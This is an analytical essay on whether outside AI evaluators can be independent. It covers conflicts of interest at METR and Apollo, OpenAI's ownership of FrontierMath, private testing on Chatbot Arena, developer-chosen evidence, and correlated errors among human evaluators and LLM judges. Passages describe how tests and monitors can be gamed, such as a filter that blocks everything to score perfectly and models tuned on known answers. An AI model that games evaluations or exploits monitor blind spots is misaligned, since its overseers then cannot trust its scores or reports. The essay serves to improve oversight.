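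The policy deals easily with shares, because an evaluator can sell them or stay off the assessment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires the second option, barring anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Discussions about a job are harder to deal with. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was in such discussions with Anthropic, but it could have taken that person off the assessment, which would have been a stronger safeguard. METR may have had nobody else who could do the work in time, but readers can't tell.

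Friendships between evaluators and developers are hard to prevent and hard to disclose fully. METR can hardly ask its staff to drop their friends, so it discloses in general terms that strong social ties exist. Readers don't learn whether the person who judged a given piece of evidence is close to the person who supplied it. Fuller disclosure would mean publishing details of people's private lives.

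Journalists who cover the same companies face the same difficulty. Transformer, a news outlet that reports on AI, has rules called *Editorial standards and ethics* that bar reporters from directly covering a company that employs their spouse. The rules also forbid staff to own AI-related funds or individual stocks in companies the outlet covers. Transformer does not disclose friendships, so it tells its readers less about them than METR does.

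Gyges thinks general disclosure falls well short of what accountants accept, and argues that auditors' rules would probably force METR to recuse itself from work on Anthropic. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. The comparison is fair for individuals but goes too far for a whole organisation. Under the accountants' code, a firm should assess how serious a close relationship is, and can often deal with it by taking the accountant involved off the audit. METR could do the same if it had enough people.

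The policy's effects ought to show in METR's reports, and one of the most critical concerns Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability available was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent.

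Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and told Anthropic that the statement was inaccurate. METR also objected to following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, since this could bias the results in one direction. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

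METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. A captured evaluator would probably not have written that, particularly as Anthropic could veto publication. METR's experience of the field also helped. It noticed that the report had overlooked how AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and it knew from its own experiments that people misjudge how much AI affects their work.

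Yet METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation. METR gives its worst grade, "critical", only to faults that make it disagree with a report's main conclusion. So when a developer's argument fails to prove a conclusion that METR believes on other grounds, METR won't grade that failure "critical". METR had good reasons for its belief, but an evaluator who shares a developer's general view of the risks will more often accept conclusions the developer hasn't proved than one who doesn't.

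Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous kinds of research because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR also thought this was likely, but did not look into it deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

METR has been open about subtler effects. In its report on AI agents inside four companies, it says its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It let any company withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Each of these decisions is reasonable, but they all favour the companies, as the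 theory of moral seduction predicts. The theory also predicts that the people involved won't notice the influence, whereas METR noticed and reported it.

### What the remedies cost in a small field

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the people they advised didn't know of this incentive, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. People did discount the disclosed advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have felt that people who had been warned could protect themselves. The effect is probably weaker for professional evaluators, who have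 reputations to protect, but they still shouldn't assume that disclosing a conflict in a report resolves it.

Recusing someone removes a particular tie to the developer, but the team also loses what that person knows. This hardly matters in a large accounting firm. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI involves six people, so recusing one would remove a sixth of the team, possibly the person who understood OpenAI's systems best.

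The ban on shares that Brundage and colleagues propose for lead auditors seems easier to justify, because it removes a large, measurable incentive without removing any knowledge. An auditor who can't yet sell her shares could audit a different developer in the meantime, provided that the shares don't give her a reason to be harsh on a rival. But limiting the ban to lead auditors looks too narrow, because a junior colleague who decides which logs the team reads may affect the result as much as the person who signs the report.

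The drawbacks of a cooling-off period depend on the direction of the move. If a developer's former employee has to wait before auditing it, the knowledge that made her worth hiring goes out of date, because companies change their models and internal tools so quickly. After one year she might still know whom to ask and where the company keeps its records, but after three she might know little more than any other competent researcher. Since the studies of other professions provide so little evidence about former employees, a short wait is probably easier to defend than a long one.

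Waiting periods for evaluators who want to join a developer have better evidence behind them, but they are hard to enforce. California, where many of these people work, voids most agreements that stop someone from taking a new job. US accounting law avoids this problem by restricting the audit firm instead. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a firm can't audit a company for a year if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers recently worked on that audit for the firm. A similar rule in AI would let a developer that disliked an evaluator disqualify the whole organisation for a year by hiring its lead reviewer. A company that loses its auditor can turn to several other large firms, but there may be only one or two evaluators able to do what METR does.

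A safer rule would make evaluators report any job discussions at once and leave the assessment until those discussions end. This would cover the period in which Cornaggia and colleagues found inflated ratings. Evaluators could still hope for a good job later, which, if Kempf is right, gives them a reason to do accurate work.

Rotation is meant to keep reviewers from becoming too familiar with a developer. US law makes the lead partner on a company's audit step down after five years. Most relationships between evaluators and developers are newer than that, so AI would need a shorter limit. Suppose an evaluator has ten people who could review a particular developer. Two own shares in it, two others left it within the past year, and two more have a partner or close friend on the team under review. Rules against all three ties would leave four people. If each review needs two of them, and anyone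 who has done two reviews must sit out the next two, the evaluator can just manage by having two pairs take turns doing two reviews each. If one of the four resigned, it would not have enough people to keep to that schedule.

None of these rules addresses shared beliefs, because a recused evaluator's replacement will probably have read the same papers and have the same worries. To bring in different views, evaluators have to recruit people with other training, such as biologists, accident investigators or bank examiners. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for organisations that lack some of the necessary expertise, an approach that would have suited METR, given its gaps in biology and cybersecurity. Newcomers take time to train, and the factory study suggests that poorly trained ones miss things. Mixed teams would be slower and argue more, but they might also question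 decisions such as surveying only a company's own staff about its model's abilities.

Kalkar and colleagues also suggest limiting the influence of any one outlook by having lawmakers, rather than evaluators, decide which risks call for regulation. Lawmakers would set the criteria, and evaluators would apply them. An evaluator's private convictions would then matter less, but lawmakers would need advice on what to include, and they would probably ask many of the same experts.

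A formal profession might eventually help. *Going Pro?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, considers how AI assurance could become one. Members of an established profession can lose their licence for bad work, so they have more at stake than their standing with clients and friends. For now, though, most members of a disciplinary panel of AI evaluators would know the person whose work they were judging.

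### Do evaluators end up serving the companies?

Some of the harshest critics of outside evaluation share the evaluators' fears about AI. They want governments to stop companies from building the most powerful systems, and they think evaluation makes this less likely. They argue that testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful if a bad result prevents its release, but they know of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked or even delayed. They also object that evaluation reverses the burden of proof, because companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, instead of having to show that it is safe. In their view, the work also takes talent and donations away from campaigns for legislation, and because evaluators call themselves independent, the public may take their silence about extinction as reassurance.

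The overlap in staff strengthens this argument because it could explain why evaluators accept such weak terms. People who share friends and career prospects with a developer's employees are likely to find it natural to cooperate with the developer and embarrassing to confront it. They may never demand the power to stop a release, even if every report they publish is accurate. Recusal and bans on owning the developer's shares would not make them more likely to demand it.

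Developers gain credibility from these relationships. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, he named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Sacks is an unlikely ally for campaigners against superintelligence, so this suspicion isn't confined to one political camp.

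METR's rules for its staff make their silence about developers harder to interpret. Its confidentiality policy, which it has published in part, bars staff from commenting on developers on the basis of non-public information. They may make specific points that public information supports, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. An organisation that holds several competitors' secrets needs rules like these. But an outsider who notices that METR's researchers rarely criticise a company in broad terms can't tell whether they are protecting confidential information or deferring to the company.

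METR has answered the charge that it lends developers legitimacy by claiming less for its work. It denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, and said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access but did not yet have them. The complaint about its silence is also weaker now that METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world needs early warnings and independent institutions to check what developers are doing.

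Defenders of evaluation add that legislators find it easier to require outside testing when organisations that can do it already exist. Illinois has since passed such a requirement, which lends this view some support. Defenders also say that revolving doors are normal wherever expertise is scarce, as in financial regulation, and that critics should judge evaluators by their conduct. That is a reasonable standard, but the studies of credit analysts applied it, and one found favouritism.

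METR's review of Anthropic's survey is a fair test of both sides' arguments. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and Anthropic could truthfully quote that agreement without the criticism. The public also learned that the lowest answer on the survey form had covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the results. Because METR published the faults it found but Anthropic could have prevented publication, the critics seem to have a stronger case that developers hold power over evaluators than that evaluators lack candour.

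## Can an evaluation be independent when the developer supplies or knows the data?

An evaluator with no personal, financial or past employment ties to a developer still needs material to examine, and most of it belongs to the developer. Sometimes the developer owns the test as well. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a collection of original and extremely hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI assembled with professional mathematicians.

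### Who owned FrontierMath?

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it kept the problems secret so that companies could not train models on them. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to email the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which it said had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, a record. A new version of Epoch's paper came out the same day and thanked OpenAI for its support. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then complained that many contributors had not known OpenAI was involved and had probably assumed that no developer would see their work.

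Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could read the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, still unfinished, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

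OpenAI set its record on FrontierMath by running the test itself, on problems it owned. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he told readers that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems, which it was still developing.

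A developer can keep a promise not to train on a test and still use the test to improve its model. As several LessWrong commenters pointed out, a developer that has the questions and answers can run dozens of small experimental models on them and keep whichever methods raise the score. The developer would learn much less if the evaluator kept the test and returned one score for each finished model. OpenAI denied having used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

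### What a held-out set can detect

Test makers create a held-out set by dividing the problems at random, giving the developer one part and keeping the other. They then run the finished model on both parts under the same conditions. A model that has become better at mathematics in general should do about equally well on each, so a higher score on the developer's part suggests that the model has learned particular answers.

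Suppose a model can solve 30 per cent of such problems without having trained on their solutions, and a test has 250 problems shared with the developer and 50 held out. If the developer has trained the model on the solutions to 100 of the shared problems, the model will solve those 100 and about 45 of the other 150, scoring 58 per cent. It will still score about 30 per cent on the held-out problems, so the evaluator can detect the training by comparing the two scores.

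A gap between a model's scores on problems whose solutions the developer has and those whose solutions it lacks can be hard to interpret. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro on FrontierMath, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) but only 237 of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The model solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. One would expect such a gap if the model had been tuned on the known solutions, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. With only 53 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be chance, so a 10-point gain from knowing the answers would usually go undetected.

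In Tier 4 the gap ran the other way, with scores of 25 per cent on the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent on those it had never seen. This gap was not statistically significant either, but Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 held out. Knowing a problem is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the held-out problems may be easier. If so, equal scores on the two parts would be a sign of tuning. Epoch could check by running models from other companies, which have had neither part. If those models also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, OpenAI's result would not suggest tuning.

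Even a larger and better-matched held-out set would miss some effects of OpenAI's access to the problems. OpenAI can read the held-out problems in the main set, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, and scores on the held-out and shared problems would then rise together. The same would happen if OpenAI had used the shared problems to choose its training methods, because methods that suit one part of the test will probably suit the other. In that case the model would really be better at problems of this kind, but readers might take the score for a sign of broader ability.

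The comparison also does not reveal faults in the test itself. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such mistakes can affect both parts equally and so produce no gap between them.

Epoch AI's later benchmarks avoid some of these difficulties by using problems with no known solutions. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17. Epoch AI noted that every model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any of the solutions, so none could have learned a published answer in training. This reasoning depends on developers reporting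 the cutoffs accurately, and it does not rule out a developer having found a solution and kept it private. For a related set of open problems, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, and its *FrontierMath* page says that all buyers get the same access and that no buyer gets exclusive access.

This approach suits mathematics because a computer can check whether a new proof is correct. Evaluators testing whether a model would deceive its users have no such checker, so they must either keep their tests secret or accept that developers will know them.

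### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The voters on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, seem about as independent as judges can be. Anyone can type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because voters don't know whose answers they are judging, any connection they have to a developer hardly matters. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that one of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

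The developers' access to the leaderboard matters much more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and Google had 10 between January and March 2025, while the academic laboratories had none.

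Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because scores vary by chance and the developer keeps the highest. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

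Arena, as the leaderboard's operators now call themselves, replied that the two scores for the identical model were within the expected margin of error. That is true, but a developer that can discard low scores benefits from this kind of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the lower figure makes sense because more votes mean smaller errors. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes, which seems right.

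The operators also pointed out that the effect of luck fades once new users vote on the released model. LMArena (2025), as they then called themselves, published a policy that September under which the score of a model tested before release remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects well for luck, although a company may already have announced its ranking by then. The policy also allows any developer to test several unreleased versions. Arena maintains that this was always allowed and that large companies simply have more models to test.

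Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of having seen more of the questions. Singh and colleagues used the number of contests each company's models had appeared in to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2 per cent. Adding Meta and Anthropic brought the total to 62.8 per cent. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's figure of 8.9 per cent covers only fully open-source models. Models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are public had another 29.7 per cent, for a total of 38.6 per cent.

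To measure how much the leaderboard data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, of which 0, 30 or 70 per cent came from the leaderboard. They then compared each copy's answers with those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions drawn from the leaderboard. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the leaderboard data had improved their performance on Arena-style questions but not their general knowledge.

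Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge and is not the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on the two correlate closely (98.6 per cent), but models trained specifically to do well on ArenaHard could be an exception. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that models could gain a similar advantage on the real leaderboard, but does not measure it. Questions do recur on the leaderboard, where 7.3 per cent of the December 2024 questions in the researchers' sample appeared again word for word in January.

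Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and Arena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues disclosed that Cohere had entered models on the leaderboard and that this experience had prompted the study. Some of their evidence also came from Cohere's access, and an outsider with no models to enter could not have collected it.

### When the developer chooses the evidence

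An evaluator investigating how a model has behaved needs logs, internal documents and often checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training). If she reads only what the developer sends her, she can find mistakes in that material but can't tell what the developer left out. Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describe such work as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Even a developer who selects material honestly can leave out logs that matter, as OpenAI did in its first search in the Hugging Face investigation.

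The simplest countermeasure is for the evaluator to choose the sample. Suppose the imaginary researcher who received 300 logs from her old employer learns that the company has 400,000 in all. If she had picked 300 at random and found no tampering, she could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 of the logs contain any. That still allows for nearly 4,000 logs with tampering, but she can't estimate the rate at all from logs the developer chose. If tampering occurs in 1 log in 1,000, she would need to read about 3,000 random logs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. For rare behaviour she should therefore also run her own searches, and use the random sample to look for kinds of tampering that neither she nor the developer thought to search for.

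An evaluator can only sample from logs she knows about, so she needs a complete index of runs, checkpoints and documents, including those the developer considers irrelevant or too sensitive to share. Official lists can be far from complete. Chatbot Arena's published code listed 47 retired models, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in contests. They could discover this because the leaderboard's activity was partly public. Inside a company, an evaluator might compare the index with records kept for another purpose, such as bills for computing time, and ask about any run that appears in only one of them.

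An evaluator who tests a checkpoint also needs to know that it is the model customers will use. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. If the developer assigns the identifier, the evaluator still has to trust the developer that the two versions match, though cryptography might eventually provide proof.

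When an evaluator can't check something, she can ask a named person at the developer to sign an attestation that the material is accurate and complete. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes terms on attestation. Signing makes a false statement riskier, though it doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. After Besiroglu mentioned OpenAI's verbal promise, one LessWrong reader told Epoch to get it in writing. A contributor to FrontierMath doubted that this would help, since nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept its word. Someone replied that a written promise would expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that OpenAI had broken it. Attestations are therefore most useful where employees can safely report false ones.

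Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator decide what evidence she needs before she sees any. She would record a plan stating the question, the system version, her methods and the evidence required, and explain any later changes. A public body would check that her requests were proportionate, and a neutral arbitrator would settle disputes. Her report would separate the planned tests from anything she explored afterwards. This makes it harder for either side to redefine the question once the results are known, but an evaluator who doesn't know what records a company keeps may plan badly.

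If evaluators never receive the evidence they need, they should say so in their report. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to list what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess, and to allow "insufficient evidence" as a valid outcome. They cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible and complete answers in time, which delayed the audits.

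If an evaluator who lacks evidence can't report "insufficient evidence", she has to approve a system she can't vouch for or condemn one that may be safe. But a developer with something to hide would much prefer that finding to "unsafe", so it deters the developer from withholding evidence only if it has consequences, such as a delayed release.

### When the developer can see the questions

Giving an evaluator more access to a model can also give the developer more information about the test. Outsiders usually test a private model through an API, a connection that sends their questions to the developer's computers and returns the answers. The developer can keep every question. For example, Cohere's researchers based part of their study of Chatbot Arena on 197,217 conversations that the leaderboard had sent to Cohere's models. A held-out set of questions may therefore stop being secret the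 first time an evaluator uses it.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy. Each side has some information that it wants to keep private (*P*) and needs some information from the other (*R*). With *D* for the developer and *E* for the evaluator, the problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

*P*<sub>D</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>D</sub> ≠ ∅

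The developer wants to protect the model's weights, design and training data, all of which would help the evaluator interpret her results. The evaluator wants to protect her questions and scoring methods. The developer may not need to see these, but it does need to know that she is staying within the agreed limits and handling its secrets safely. The obvious way to check is to monitor her work, which would reveal the test to the developer.

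Even a developer that never sees the questions can benefit from knowing the scoring method. If an evaluator measures only the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, the developer can get a perfect score by blocking everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the emission controls properly only then. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

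Some developers offer not to keep records of certain customers' queries, but an evaluator has no clear way to confirm that they don't. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one away from the company's API. This limits the damage from a leak, but it leaves the most secret questions unused on the models people most want to test.

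One solution is a trusted intermediary who can see both the model and the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers have to give up some control, and both sides have to find someone they trust. That person would need much the same independence and expertise as the evaluator.

Cryptography could replace some of that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score without disclosing the weights. The schemes Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect the model but let its owner see the whole audit. They knew of no work on proving that an API's operator is not recording evaluators' questions, which is the guarantee evaluators most need.

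Secure enclaves come closer. These are sealed areas of a computer chip that run a program while hiding its data even from the machine's owner. The developer could put in its model, the evaluator could put in her questions, and only the score would come out. Researchers have shown that this can work, but only for benchmarks, and their demonstration revealed the model's design to the evaluator. A longer investigation, in which the evaluator uses each answer to choose the next question, would be much harder to run this way. An enclave also wouldn't help an evaluator who is reading logs, because it can't show that the developer put in all of them.

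Keeping the evaluator's methods secret from the developer can also make an evaluation less effective. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather have developers give evaluators more information than have evaluators reveal their methods. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think the greater independence may well be worth it.

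Keeping questions secret also prevents outside critics from finding mistakes in them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body to check evaluators' work, and more openness about tests that don't involve national security. FrontierMath is a good argument for some check of this kind, because almost no one could see its problems and more than a third of them needed correcting.

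## Do evaluators who share the developers' methods share their mistakes?

A second evaluation is useful mainly for finding faults that the first one missed. Evaluators who use the same methods are more likely to miss the same faults, in which case the second evaluation adds little. The imaginary researcher who reran the developer's staged tasks had this problem.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two evaluators each miss a serious fault 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it in 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). The correlation between their misses, written ρ, is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always fall on the same cases. If each evaluator misses a proportion *p* of faults, the proportion that both miss is

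*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 per cent. The second evaluator catches 80 per cent of the faults that the first one missed when their misses are unrelated, but only 40 per cent when the correlation is 0.5, although her skill is the same in both cases.

Readers who don't know that the evaluators' misses are correlated will be too reassured by a second clean report. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of systems had a serious fault, one clean report left about an 8 per cent chance of such a fault. A second lowers that chance to less than 2 per cent if the misses are unrelated, but only to about 5 per cent if their correlation is 0.5.

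Correlated misses are also hard to notice, because the evaluators agree with each other. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they caught both times. Two evaluators could estimate the number of faults in a system the same way, by multiplying the numbers they each found and dividing by the number they both found. For example, a system might have 100 faults, of which each evaluator finds 80. If their misses are unrelated, they would both find 64 of the same faults, and the formula would give 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. They would have found 96 between them, so they would correctly conclude that four remained. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both find 72 of the same faults, and the formula would give about 89. They would have found 88 between them, so they would conclude that about one remained when there were 12.

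Evaluators sometimes estimate a quantity instead, such as how often an agent succeeds at hacking tasks. Averaging several estimates helps because the errors partly cancel out, but they cancel less if they are correlated. If *n* evaluators have equally variable errors and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

unrelated evaluators. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4. Hiring more of them would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would make the original four worth 2.5. The formula doesn't cover an error that every evaluator makes by the same amount every time, which averaging cannot reduce at all.

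No one seems to have measured ρ for teams that evaluate AI systems. The best evidence comes from computer programs and language models.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. To make critical systems more reliable, some had separate teams write the same program, then ran all the versions together and took the majority answer. The benefit of this method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs, and its supporters generally assumed they would. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

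Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write programs to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They gave all the students the same specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. A program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it counted as finished. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

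Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so such tests expected from the programs' individual failure rates if their failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults occurred at both universities.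 The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of them.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. They had studied only one small problem, and they accepted that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than the theory predicted. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

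If that is right, even evaluators who have never met will miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. The students shared little more than a specification and parts of their education. AI evaluators often also share tests, tools and beliefs about which risks matter, so their misses may well be more strongly correlated.

### Language models as graders and analysts

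Evaluators now use language models to grade other models' answers and to read transcripts, as METR and Redwood did after the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers can measure the mistakes models share much more easily than those human teams share, because they can give many models the same thousands of questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. Each question on the second leaderboard had three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this agreement,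 because two good models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

When evaluators use one model's answers to grade another's, these shared errors raise the second model's score, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

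Measuring similarity takes some care, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.81 + 0.01). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore build on a measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

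similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less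 similar without also changing its ability. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Two studies from 2026 apply the formula for correlated estimates to panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8 per cent. However, some of the sentences were ambiguous, and disagreeing with the majority about those is a less serious error than overlooking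 a break-in.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models which response was better in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between Google's own Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and a small open one, the correlation was only 0.07.

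How similar models are may depend on the task. Anthropic has described research that tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to choose between competing principles, and the models responded very differently to many of them. An evaluator might therefore learn more from a panel of models from different companies on questions of value than on questions of fact, although she would have no answer key for checking which model was right.

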